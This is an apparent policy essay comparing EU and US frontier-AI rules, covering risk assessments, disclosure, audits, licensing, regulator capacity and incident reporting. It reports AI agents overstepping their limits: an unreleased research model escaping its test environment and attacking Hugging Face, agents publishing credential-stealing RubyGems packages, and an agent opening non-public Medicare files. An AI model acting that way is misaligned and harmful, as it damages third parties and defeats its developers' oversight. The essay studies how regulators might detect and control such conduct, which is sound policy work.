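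Access for researchers may be the most useful of the new duties. Vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, and other researchers, including those at non-profit groups, can use data that is publicly accessible on the service. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Vermeulen and Lemoine think researchers could study ChatGPT in the same way, since the DSA requires companies to assess effects on media pluralism. The local newspaper that Gondwe worried about would then have some evidence to cite, whereas the AI Act offers it nothing similar.

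### When one law counts for the other

Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, if a company builds a general-purpose model into a very large platform or search engine, the DSA's rules on risk apply to it. The company is then presumed to meet the corresponding duties of the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. A company cannot, however, satisfy the DSA by complying with the AI Act.

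A sound DSA assessment of how ChatGPT's search service affects elections could therefore spare OpenAI a second one under the AI Act. OpenAI should still have to test whether the model can break into a company's network, because that danger does not come from the search service. The DSA designation also does not cover the products of other businesses that buy access to OpenAI's models.

The more broadly the Commission reads "related systems", the more of ChatGPT's risks the DSA covers, and the further the presumption extends. A broad reading of the DSA could therefore slightly weaken the frontier law, unless the Commission insists that dangerous capabilities always count as a separate risk. The recital's wording makes this more likely to matter, because someone, usually the developer, must first identify the additional risk. Lena-Maria Boswald, of the German think-tank Interface, expects the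 two laws to add to each other. She said that the DSA could widen the scope of the risk duties OpenAI already has, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*.

### What each law misses

The DSA's top tier leaves out:

- most risks before release, since a model in a laboratory has no users (a designated company must assess a new feature in advance if it could seriously affect the listed risks, but that is a duty about the service);
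- a dangerous model with few users in the EU, or one that businesses run inside their own software;
- conversations in which a chatbot never searches the web, if the narrow reading is right.

The AI Act's rules for the top tier leave out:

- harm from smaller or older models, such as false accusations against private individuals;
- the way content spreads once someone has posted it;
- any right for outside researchers to see a developer's data;
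- possibly, models that a company only uses internally.

The last of these matters because the Hugging Face break-in came mostly from an unreleased research model. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, so OpenAI could argue that the Act did not cover its research model when the break-in happened. But the Act requires developers to consider risks from a model's development as well as its use, and Virkkunen treats the incidents as ones that companies must report. The Act probably covers a model on its way to release, but is much less certain to cover one that is never released. The DSA would not have helped in either case.

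### Can platform law stretch this far?

Vermeulen and Lemoine think the designation proves that the DSA can cover services that did not exist when legislators wrote it. They argued for this result three years earlier, when ChatGPT was about to gain web access. In their view, Article 34 lets the Commission look well beyond ChatGPT's search function. A model's training data and its choice of sources both affect what millions of people read, so both belong in the assessment even if the chat function is not a related system. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had likewise called it legally necessary to define a search engine by what it does.

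Some evidence already supports them. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) report that companies treat generative AI as part of nearly every category of harm in this year's DSA risk reports, whereas last year most rated it as an emerging threat. Google added risks about people who discuss suicide with an AI or form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. It assessed these conversational harms under a law about platforms and search.

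Others see problems with applying the DSA to ChatGPT. Christoph Schmon of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the designation uncharted territory because the DSA was not designed for generative AI. He expects users to benefit from more transparency, but he told The Insider, in *OpenAI способна настроить ChatGPT в соответствии с требованиями ЕС*, that clumsy changes to the chatbot's answers could easily restrict freedom of expression and information.

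The legal basis is fragile too. ChatGPT is in the top tier because it searches the web. A chatbot that gave equally bad advice to as many people but never searched would not be. A company near the threshold could stay below it by making its chatbot search less often, although searching tends to make answers about current events more reliable. OpenAI is too far above the threshold to be tempted. A Commission source told Agence Europe in May that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is, so the rules again depend on the product around the model.

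On 17 September, less than three weeks after the designation, the Commission proposed a law that would regulate conversation directly. Mondaq's *EU KIDS Act* explains that companion apps and general chatbots would have duties on design, testing, monitoring and parental control, with fines of up to 6 per cent of turnover. The proposal suggests some doubt about whether the DSA reaches the chat, since a legislature confident in its platform law would have had less reason to write separate rules for chatbots. It is not quite an admission that the DSA falls short, because it also covers social networks, which the DSA plainly does reach, and small companies that would never have 45 million users.

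Stretching the DSA to cover ChatGPT seems reasonable for questions about what people read and see, and it gives outsiders information about ChatGPT that they have never had. But it does not come close to replacing the AI Act. Even on the broadest reading, the DSA deals with risks from a service offered to the public, and the most serious risks of a frontier model can arise when there is no such service.

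### Who decides what the risk is?

Both laws require companies to identify their own risks and choose how to reduce them. Palumbo calls this a "quasi-regulatory" task. A company can consult a large body of case law on what the right to privacy means, but nothing comparable exists for "civic discourse", and people disagree about it for political reasons. There is also no accepted theory of how a feed or a chatbot damages a society, so there is no agreed way to measure the damage. Palumbo also finds nothing in either law to suggest that a company must act on every risk it identifies, so the company has discretion, under the Commission's supervision.

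If some users complained that ChatGPT's answers about immigration were slanted, OpenAI could treat this as a threat to civic discourse, as discrimination or as ordinary disagreement. It could test the answers against a panel of experts, or ask a sample of users whether the answers seemed fair. These choices could easily produce opposite conclusions, and OpenAI makes all of them before the auditor or the Commission sees anything. The result is a political judgement, though it may look like a technical finding. Vergnolle's reading of X's reports shows how much a company can decide for itself, since X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on its service as a "low risk item".

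EU law gives this objection some support. Since *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), the EU's Court of Justice has limited the power of EU institutions to give other bodies wide discretion over policy. A critic could argue that requiring companies to balance free expression against civic discourse gives them that kind of discretion. The likely reply is that companies only manage their own services and that the Commission can overrule them. That reply is weaker if the Commission has no definition of its own to apply.

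Alternatively, the legislature could write the risks and measures into the law. Such a law would be more predictable, but legislators in 2022 would not have thought to include a chatbot that sells adverts beside its answers. A written risk assessment also lets other people challenge the company's reasoning. Scott and Jahangir report that Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that users would move to less safe alternatives. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. An auditor can evidently fail the company that selected it. But Pornhub had kept its policy after the first failure, so the audit alone changed little.

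This criticism applies less to the AI Act, at least for developers that signed the Code. They cannot leave cyberattacks or weapons out of an assessment, because the Code lists them. They still propose how much of each risk is acceptable, much as OpenAI set its own terms for rating Astra. The Commission may disagree with a developer's choice, and since August it has been able to demand the supporting evidence.

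## How demanding should the duty be: disclosure, audit or prior approval?

A legislature can require a developer to publish how it handles dangerous models (disclosure), to have an outsider check its conduct (audit), or to get the government's permission before it trains or releases a model (prior approval). California and New York have chosen disclosure, and Illinois has added an audit. Two federal proposals go further in some respects, but neither would require prior approval for every new model.

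| Law or proposal | Who owes the main duties | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP with yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | As in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents, plus a filed statement of ownership | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
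| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit | As in New York | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Great American AI Act | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework | $1 million per day | None (discussion draft) |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Framework, yearly audit, registration, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day | Mostly one year after enactment |

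### Disclosure in California and New York

SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. The text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a crime such as theft that the model commits without meaningful human supervision; or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The definition does not cover a chatbot that encourages one teenager's suicide or slants its answers about an election.

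A developer above both the compute and the revenue thresholds must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to explain how the company decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does about that danger, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. The company sets its own thresholds for what counts as catastrophically dangerous. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. About every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any risk assessments of models it uses internally. The EU's AI Act is unclear about internal use.

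New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs by requiring a large developer to file a statement naming its main owners and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. It also lets an office in the Department of Financial Services write detailed rules and consider further reporting requirements. Unlike California's law, it does not protect employees who report dangers.

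Disclosure requires little of the regulator. Officials must collect documents and notice if any are missing, but they don't need to know whether a model is safe. The law relies on researchers, journalists, customers and the company's own staff to read the reports and react. This is a reasonable start when the state knows much less than the companies. California's legislature acknowledged that leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks, though not all of them reported consistently.

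The most likely failure is that companies will publish boilerplate, and the penalties may encourage it. A company that breaks its own framework can face a fine, so a precise promise is riskier than a vague one. Suppose one developer promises to have outsiders test whether each of its models could help with biological weapons, and another promises to "consider" such tests. If both skip the tests once, only the first has clearly broken its promise. Both states also let companies redact trade secrets and security details.

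One sign of failure would be a series of reports in which little changes except the model's name. Another would be companies weakening their frameworks shortly before a release, which they are allowed to do if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. An empty register of incidents would be harder to interpret, because in both states the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A model's deception can count without an injury, but only if it is aimed at the developer's controls, occurs outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that it would not have to report a similar one.

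### Audit in Illinois

California's legislators considered requiring outside audits, and a "kill switch" for some AI, but left both out of SB 53, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the yearly audit the most significant difference between the Illinois law and the other two.

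The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the auditor to have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

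The auditor has to decide whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements, which include following its own framework. The auditor mostly does not judge whether that framework is any good. An audit can therefore reveal that a company broke its commitments, but it does little about commitments that were too weak to begin with.

Illinois relies on auditors to understand the models, so the state does not have to understand them itself. The law calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", which accountants have developed over generations but frontier AI safety still largely lacks. No state agency has to approve the auditor. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency are entitled only to the redacted report, so they may find it hard to tell a careful audit from a superficial one.

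The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. This is an old problem in accounting. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company, which collapsed in 2001. Illinois bans payment by results, but its ban on financial interests does not clearly stop an auditor from selling advice to the developer it audits. Paid auditors can still be strict, and Pornhub failed its audits under the Digital Services Act two years running. Warning signs of lenient auditing would be developers that change auditors after criticism, auditors that depend on one developer for most of their income, and serious incidents soon after clean reports.

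### One developer under three laws

A hypothetical developer has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice the threshold in all three states. It had revenue of $600 million in each of 2025 and 2026, does business in all three states, and plans to release a new frontier model on 1 March 2027.

The developer's duties in California have already begun. By now it should have published a framework, started sending summaries of its internal-use assessments, and given the staff who manage serious risks an anonymous way to report dangers. It must publish the new model's accompanying report by the day of release.

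The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, a developer it covers must have a disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in the state, and must renew the statement at least every two years. The statement covers matters such as names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the Act gives officials no power to reject a company because its model is dangerous, so filing is not like obtaining a licence. The developer's framework must also describe its methods "in detail", which the California version might not do.

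Illinois requires a similar statement from the same day, renewed every year. The start date for reports on new models is less clear. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) gives 2028 as the start date for the transparency duties, but the Act delays only the framework and the audit. The developer should therefore publish an Illinois report with its March release, which would take little extra work because the other two states require nearly the same document. Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable.

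Suppose the developer learns on 1 April 2027 that its model has caused a critical safety incident. It must tell New York and Illinois by 4 April and California by 16 April. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. If it reports to none of the three states, and each treats this as a first violation, the fines total at most $3 million, or 0.5 per cent of its yearly revenue. The EU's AI Act would allow a fine of about $18 million for a developer with the same revenue.

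From 1 January 2028 the developer must meet the Illinois framework duty and hire an auditor every year. But if its revenue fell to $450 million in 2027, it would no longer count as a large developer in 2028 and would not need a framework or an audit. It would still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about new models, such as their intended uses. All three laws reserve their main fines for large developers, so a smaller company could ignore these remaining duties without risking those fines. This makes the concern about small laboratories with powerful models more serious.

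### The federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would require large developers to publish frameworks much like California's, with the same threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, welcomed the attention to catastrophic risk but thought the draft too weak to justify displacing state laws.

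In July the same sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of that broader plan. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent it to two committees on 23 July. In mid-November it was still a bill, with 11 co-sponsors, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

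The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines a compute threshold with the kind of spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. The developer in the example would count as large if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. If it then published no framework for 90 days, it could owe daily penalties totalling $90 million, or 15 per cent of its yearly revenue.

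The bill also defines an incident more broadly, covering any loss of control of a model and any unauthorised access to its weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would therefore be much more likely to trigger a report. However, officials could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to pass a new law to cover dangerous models trained with less computing power.

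Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would face a stricter check. At least every six months, an independent verifier would assess whether their safeguards were adequate, as well as whether they had followed their own frameworks. A model's expected benefits would have to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This addresses the problem of weak promises, but it may tolerate a great deal of danger. If a verifier compared only expected values, a model worth $50 billion to the public would pass with a 10 per cent chance of causing a $200 billion disaster, because the expected loss would be $20 billion. It would fail only if the chance reached 25 per cent. Few people would accept those odds for a bridge, and the regulations would need to make clear whether the bill requires something stricter.

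The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, including one the developer used only internally. This power differs from prior approval mainly in that the bill would let a developer go ahead until the government had grounds to stop it, rather than requiring the developer to satisfy the government first.

### Permission before training or release

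In April 2026 Anthropic chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview widely and gave a small group of critical-infrastructure providers access so they could fix their security flaws. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argues that the public should not have to depend on a company's restraint. The essay suggests that governments could license training runs above a compute threshold and make access to large computing clusters conditional on a risk assessment. It also proposes that regulators test finished models and block the release of those whose abilities exceed a limit set in advance.

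To license training, officials would have to judge a model that does not exist yet. They could examine the developer's security, its plans and the size of the run, but they could only guess at what the model would be able to do. Deciding whether to permit release is easier because officials can test the finished model. The essay favors involving the regulator at that stage, so that companies remain free to train, test and refine their models. But a release permit would not cover internal use, so it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

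Just Security compares this power to bank stress tests, in which a regulator imagines a severe recession and calculates whether each bank would still have enough capital. There is no comparable measure for a frontier model. In the United States, a bank that does badly normally stays open, though it may have to limit its dividends. So the comparison supports repeated checks on a company that is already operating, like those in the FRONTIER Act, at least as well as it supports permission before release.

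Other supporters of licensing compare AI to medicines and aircraft. Before a company can sell a drug, it must show in trials that the drug is safe and effective for a stated purpose. Regulators know what to count, such as recoveries, side effects and deaths. A frontier model has thousands of purposes, and its worst effects may depend on a skilled attacker whom no trial included. Medicine shows that a society can accept delay in return for safety, but an approval system also needs a great deal of agreement about evidence.

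Aviation regulators approve an aircraft's design against detailed standards, many of which came from investigations of crashes. Regulators of frontier AI have few serious accidents to learn from. Approval can also fail when the applicant knows more than the regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of these aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator that relied on developers to run and interpret its tests could fail in the same way.

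Even a competent regulator could do harm if it were slow. If a review took six months, defenders would wait that long for a tool that might find flaws in their networks, while rivals abroad could release similar models. The developer could keep using the model internally during the review, unless the licence covered that. Large companies have the money to wait and to hire people who know how to get approval, but the developer with $600 million in revenue might run out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress in 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models. He may have been sincere, but established companies sometimes benefit from rules that are expensive for newcomers.

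A growing queue, or several years in which no new company won approval, would suggest that the approval system was too slow or protected incumbents. If the agency approved every model, the models might all be safe, or officials might be failing to find the dangers. To tell which, someone would have to check whether approved models later showed dangers that the agency's tests had missed.

Some members of Congress want more than a licence. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the capacity to enter secured systems without authorisation. In AISI's tests, models that OpenAI had already built could do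 this once AISI disabled their safeguards. The ban might therefore cover existing models if meeting that criterion alone were enough.

The case for requiring approval of every frontier model looks weak, because nobody can yet say with much confidence what standard a model should have to meet. The case is stronger for requiring approval based on a short list of abilities that officials can test, such as breaking into well-defended networks. But Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection applies here, because developers would have a reason not to look for those abilities. The regulator would therefore have to do the testing itself, and quickly.

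### Specific rules or broad principles

Any of these duties can be written as a general principle or a specific rule. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the principle that frontier systems "should be safe and secure" with a rule that developers must test for dangerous abilities using a particular protocol. With a rule, companies know what to do and regulators can prove a violation more easily. But rules can become outdated, and they encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, although companies are less certain what they require and regulators find them more expensive to enforce.

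AISI's hacking tests show how quickly a rule that names a specific test could become outdated. Suppose a law passed in April 2026 had required every developer to run The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network, and to add safeguards if a model completed it. By December AISI had moved on to a much harder network, so a developer could have obeyed the law without testing for the abilities that now matter most. A principle that developers must test for serious hacking ability with the best available methods would have stayed useful.

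Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend starting mainly with principles and becoming more specific as knowledge improves, though they would write some requirements as rules from the start. A deadline for incident reports, such as 72 hours, is an obvious candidate because checking whether a company met it doesn't require settled science. They say their approach requires regulators and outside experts to supervise companies closely from the start, and governments to urgently build up their own expertise.

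This advice is weakest in assuming that regulators with limited knowledge can still judge a company's safety practices better than they could write detailed rules. That is often true, since a restaurant inspector can recognise a dirty kitchen without being able to write the hygiene rules. It is less obviously true when a developer presents a 200-page argument that its model cannot help anyone make a weapon. Schuett and colleagues also assume that companies can cope with uncertainty, which Google can do more easily than a firm with $600 million in revenue. They accept that more specific rules may be better if these assumptions are wrong.

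The state laws follow this advice only in part. They set specific rules for documents and deadlines, but they mostly let each company write its own safety standard, without imposing even a general principle that its models must be safe. New York can at least add detailed reporting rules without returning to the legislature. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days from enactment to set minimum requirements for frameworks. That is fast for a field whose methods are still changing, but officials would have to review the requirements every year.

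### Duties where platform law gives immunity

These laws require a large frontier developer to write plans, follow them and report to the state, even if its models never hurt anyone. Section 230, by contrast, shields a social network from most lawsuits over users' posts, whether or not it moderates them. The difference is smaller in Europe, where the Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to assess risks and pay for audits.

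The state laws do not give victims a new right to sue, and only the attorney general can seek the main fines. But victims can still sue under existing law, and the documents the state laws require could help them. If a hospital lost its records to a developer's escaped agent, its lawyers could compare the developer's published framework with what the developer's staff had done, and an Illinois audit might already have recorded the difference.

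## Can the state do the job?

A few officials could check whether every large developer in California has published a safety framework. If the state also wanted to test models for hacking ability before release, it would need people who can build such a test, access to unreleased models, and the legal power to act on a bad result. An agency may have one of these and lack the others, so it helps to assess each separately.

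A legislator can check whether an agency has six of the things it needs to regulate frontier AI: expert staff, access to models before release, computing power, information about incidents, legal powers, and speed. Speed matters because an agency that takes a year to study a model may finish after the developer has replaced it.

### Five agencies compared

| Agency | Who pays for it | Access to company information | Power to fine |
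|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, for frontier models | The EU budget | Compulsory since August 2026 | Yes, through the Commission |
| The Commission's DSA team | Mainly a yearly fee on the largest platforms and search engines | Compulsory | Yes |
| Ofcom, for online safety | Fees on large services | Compulsory | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | The UK government | Voluntary | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The US government | Voluntary | No |

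Platform regulators have compulsory powers and receive income from the companies they supervise. Ofcom can demand documents and interview staff, and withholding information from it can be a crime. AISI and CAISI, by contrast, test models with the voluntary cooperation of developers. A developer that disliked AISI's findings on one model could decline to provide the next.

Britain has invested in AISI even though its access is voluntary. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) estimates that AISI receives roughly ten times as much funding as CAISI, and AISI already had well over 100 staff in early 2025. The AI Office can order a developer to cooperate but has fewer people to examine what it gets. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in a parliamentary reply this year that the office had more than 140 staff. Only a little over 40 of them work in its AI safety unit, most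 with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The European Commission's page gives a total of more than 125. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people in July.

A wider count that includes the unit for regulation and compliance comes to 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The article expects about 40 more posts during 2027, which would bring the total to about 111. Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Lawfare adds that the DSA team started with more staff and with years of experience enforcing competition law. It also finds that few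 independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, so the AI Office can't easily hire outside expertise to fill its gaps.

Winter and Bullock blame governments' hiring problems on private pay that can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude, slow recruitment and, in the EU, political pressure to balance nationalities. The AI Office has still attracted some good people. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* mentions 27 technology specialists from two early hiring rounds, and Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, was the safety unit's first member. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, who works on the verification and control of AI systems, as lead scientific adviser.

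Computing power is probably a smaller obstacle than finding people who can design test networks and interpret what happens in them, at least for tests that run on the developer's own servers. GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts on AISI's hardest network cost about $168 each, so a dozen would cost about $2,000. An agency might want to run a model itself if it doubted that the company had supplied the version it planned to release, and that would require much more hardware. Britain is better placed than most countries to do this because AISI can use Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol.

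### Who can see the evidence

A platform regulator does not have to find most of its evidence itself, because users, journalists, researchers and competitors can see what a social network carries, and many of them complain. In January 2026, for example, the Commission opened an investigation into X after manipulated sexual images appeared there (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). But outsiders can't see what a teenager's feed showed her, or why, so the DSA gives vetted researchers a right to internal data.

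People outside a frontier developer can probe a chatbot once it is released, and they often find ways round its safeguards. But they can't examine a model the developer hasn't released, or see what a released model would do with its safeguards switched off. AISI could hardly have tested Astra in that state without OpenAI's cooperation.

A regulator that relies on a developer's reports will miss whatever the developer misses, and even the developer may not know what its models are doing. According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face disclosed it, although there had been warning signs weeks earlier that OpenAI missed.

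The state can also get information from a developer's own staff. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office runs a secure inbox through which engineers, contractors and compliance staff can anonymously report a problem and answer follow-up questions. Companies that build products on someone else's model can lodge a formal complaint about the developer. Members of the public have less chance to help, because the general complaints tool excludes the duties on general-purpose models. Someone who suspects that a frontier developer skipped its safety tests therefore can't use it. The tool also doesn't accept anonymous complaints.

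Whistleblowing also depends on what the law protects. Winter and Bullock note that EU law generally protects people who report a breach of EU law, but not those who report a danger that breaks no rule. California's SB 53 protects people who report dangers, but only if their job is to assess or manage catastrophic risk. An engineer on another team who noticed an agent leaving its test environment might not be protected. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would fill much of that gap.

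The state can also learn about incidents from victims. HSF Kramer explains that an organisation in the UK or the EU must still report a personal data breach when the attacker is an AI agent with no human directing it. These reports give the state some information that the developer does not control, but only if the victim notices the intrusion and personal data are involved. Even then, the victim may not know whose agent it was.

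### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A report of the incident reached Australia on 10 September, at least ten weeks later. Before then, Australian officials could have learned of it only by detecting the access themselves.

Either OpenAI was slow to discover what its agent had done, or it knew and was slow to report it. A regulator would want to find out which, because the first calls for better monitoring and the second for a penalty. To do so, it would need the power to demand the company's logs.

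A reporting deadline would not necessarily have helped. New York's 72-hour deadline, for example, would run from when the developer learned of an incident, and a developer that monitors its agents badly learns of fewer incidents. The report would also have gone to New York, and none of the American state laws requires a developer to warn a foreign government whose files its agent has opened.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a set of analyses from the Institute for Law & AI, where Winter and Bullock work, proposes changes to California's law, SB 53, after the governor ordered a review of its incident rules. Developers would have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not benefit from failing to look for them. They would also have to report a model's escape from their controls, or an attack that it carried out on its own, whether or not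 anyone was hurt. Engineers can observe these events, whereas SB 53 partly relies on the developer's judgement that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

LawAI also found that the reports contain very little. A developer only has to state when the incident happened, why the law covers it and whether the model was in internal use, and give a "short and plain" account of events. California's Office of Emergency Services cannot use the law to order a technical investigation, and it cannot pass a report to other developers whose models might fail in the same way. LawAI proposes letting the office compel records and testimony, examine the systems with outside experts and send confidential warnings, and requiring developers to keep the evidence for five years. The office mostly deals with fires and earthquakes, so it would need to hire people able to use these powers.

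### What counts as a serious incident

The EU's AI Act requires developers in its top tier to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. Legislators wrote the definition of "serious incident" when the draft law covered only AI systems with a particular purpose, such as software for hiring. They added the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, but did not adapt the definition.

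An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- someone's death or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

LawAI applies this list to the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and no public information suggests a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. That leaves harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. If so, an agent that wrecked a factory's turbine would have caused a serious incident, but one that copied a million passwords might not have. The Medicare case fits the list just as poorly, since the agent apparently opened files without damaging anything.

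The Commission has tried to solve this problem without changing the law. Its guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, contains a similar commitment. Both mention a model that copies itself out of a secure environment, so LawAI argues that they cover a model that attacks as well as one that is stolen. This reading fits the purpose of the reporting duty, which is to tell the regulator about dangers it cannot see. However, neither document binds a court, and a developer such as Meta, which refused to sign the Code, could insist on the Act's narrower wording.

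OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, but not an earlier one. In May its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Users could see the packages but could not tell from a suspicious package which company's agent wrote it. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Australian files. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain these gaps, which is a charitable but plausible reading.

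The Act's exemption for models still in development adds to the doubt. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) finds it unclear how it applies when a model leaves a supposedly sealed test and attacks a real company. LawAI suspects that the break-in was reportable partly by luck. An internal model was mainly responsible, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale on 9 July while the incident was under way, also took part. Because Sol had been released, the incident fell under the Act, and a useful report then had to describe the unreleased model as well. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting the incident.

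The easiest fix would be for the AI Office to amend its guidelines to clearly include attacks by models, and near misses that show a material increase in risk. LawAI also suggests borrowing from aviation, where people who report a mistake can gain some protection from punishment. This would probably produce more reports, but it would need an exception for reckless conduct, as aviation schemes usually have. Otherwise, developers could escape fines for such conduct by confessing first. Under the present rules, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, but it does not guarantee immunity.

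### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 two developers committed to hosting embedded evaluators, people from an outside organisation who work inside the developer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the commitment in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

An evaluator based at an AI company could watch training runs, read logs and talk to engineers before anything went wrong. That could have helped in May, when OpenAI's agents first showed the behaviour that led to the attack on Hugging Face. American bank supervisors keep examiners inside the largest banks for similar reasons.

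Those examiners have legal authority, so a bank can't ask them to leave. Under a voluntary arrangement, the company can decide which teams the evaluators visit, what they may publish and when the visit ends. OpenAI set such a limit after the break-in by confining METR and Redwood Research to one week of July. The pledges will be worth much more if the evaluators can tell a regulator what they find without the company's permission. According to LawAI, Mackenzie Arnold, who directs its work on American policy, said at a public event in August that voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient" and asked for compulsory reporting, powers to investigate, and a better view of how companies use models internally.

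### From law to first fine

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022, and its duties began to apply to the first group of very large platforms in August 2023. The Commission imposed its first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025. X had kept a poor archive of its adverts, obstructed researchers' access to public data, and used a paid blue tick that misled users about whose identity it had checked. Fines have probably come faster since then. The trade press reported a total of about €870 million by August 2026, which would mean roughly €750 million in fines in the eight months or so after the first.

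Ofcom issued its first fine under the Online Safety Act in October 2025, two years after the Act passed. It fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer requests for information. Regulators apparently struggle to get information even when much of the content is public.

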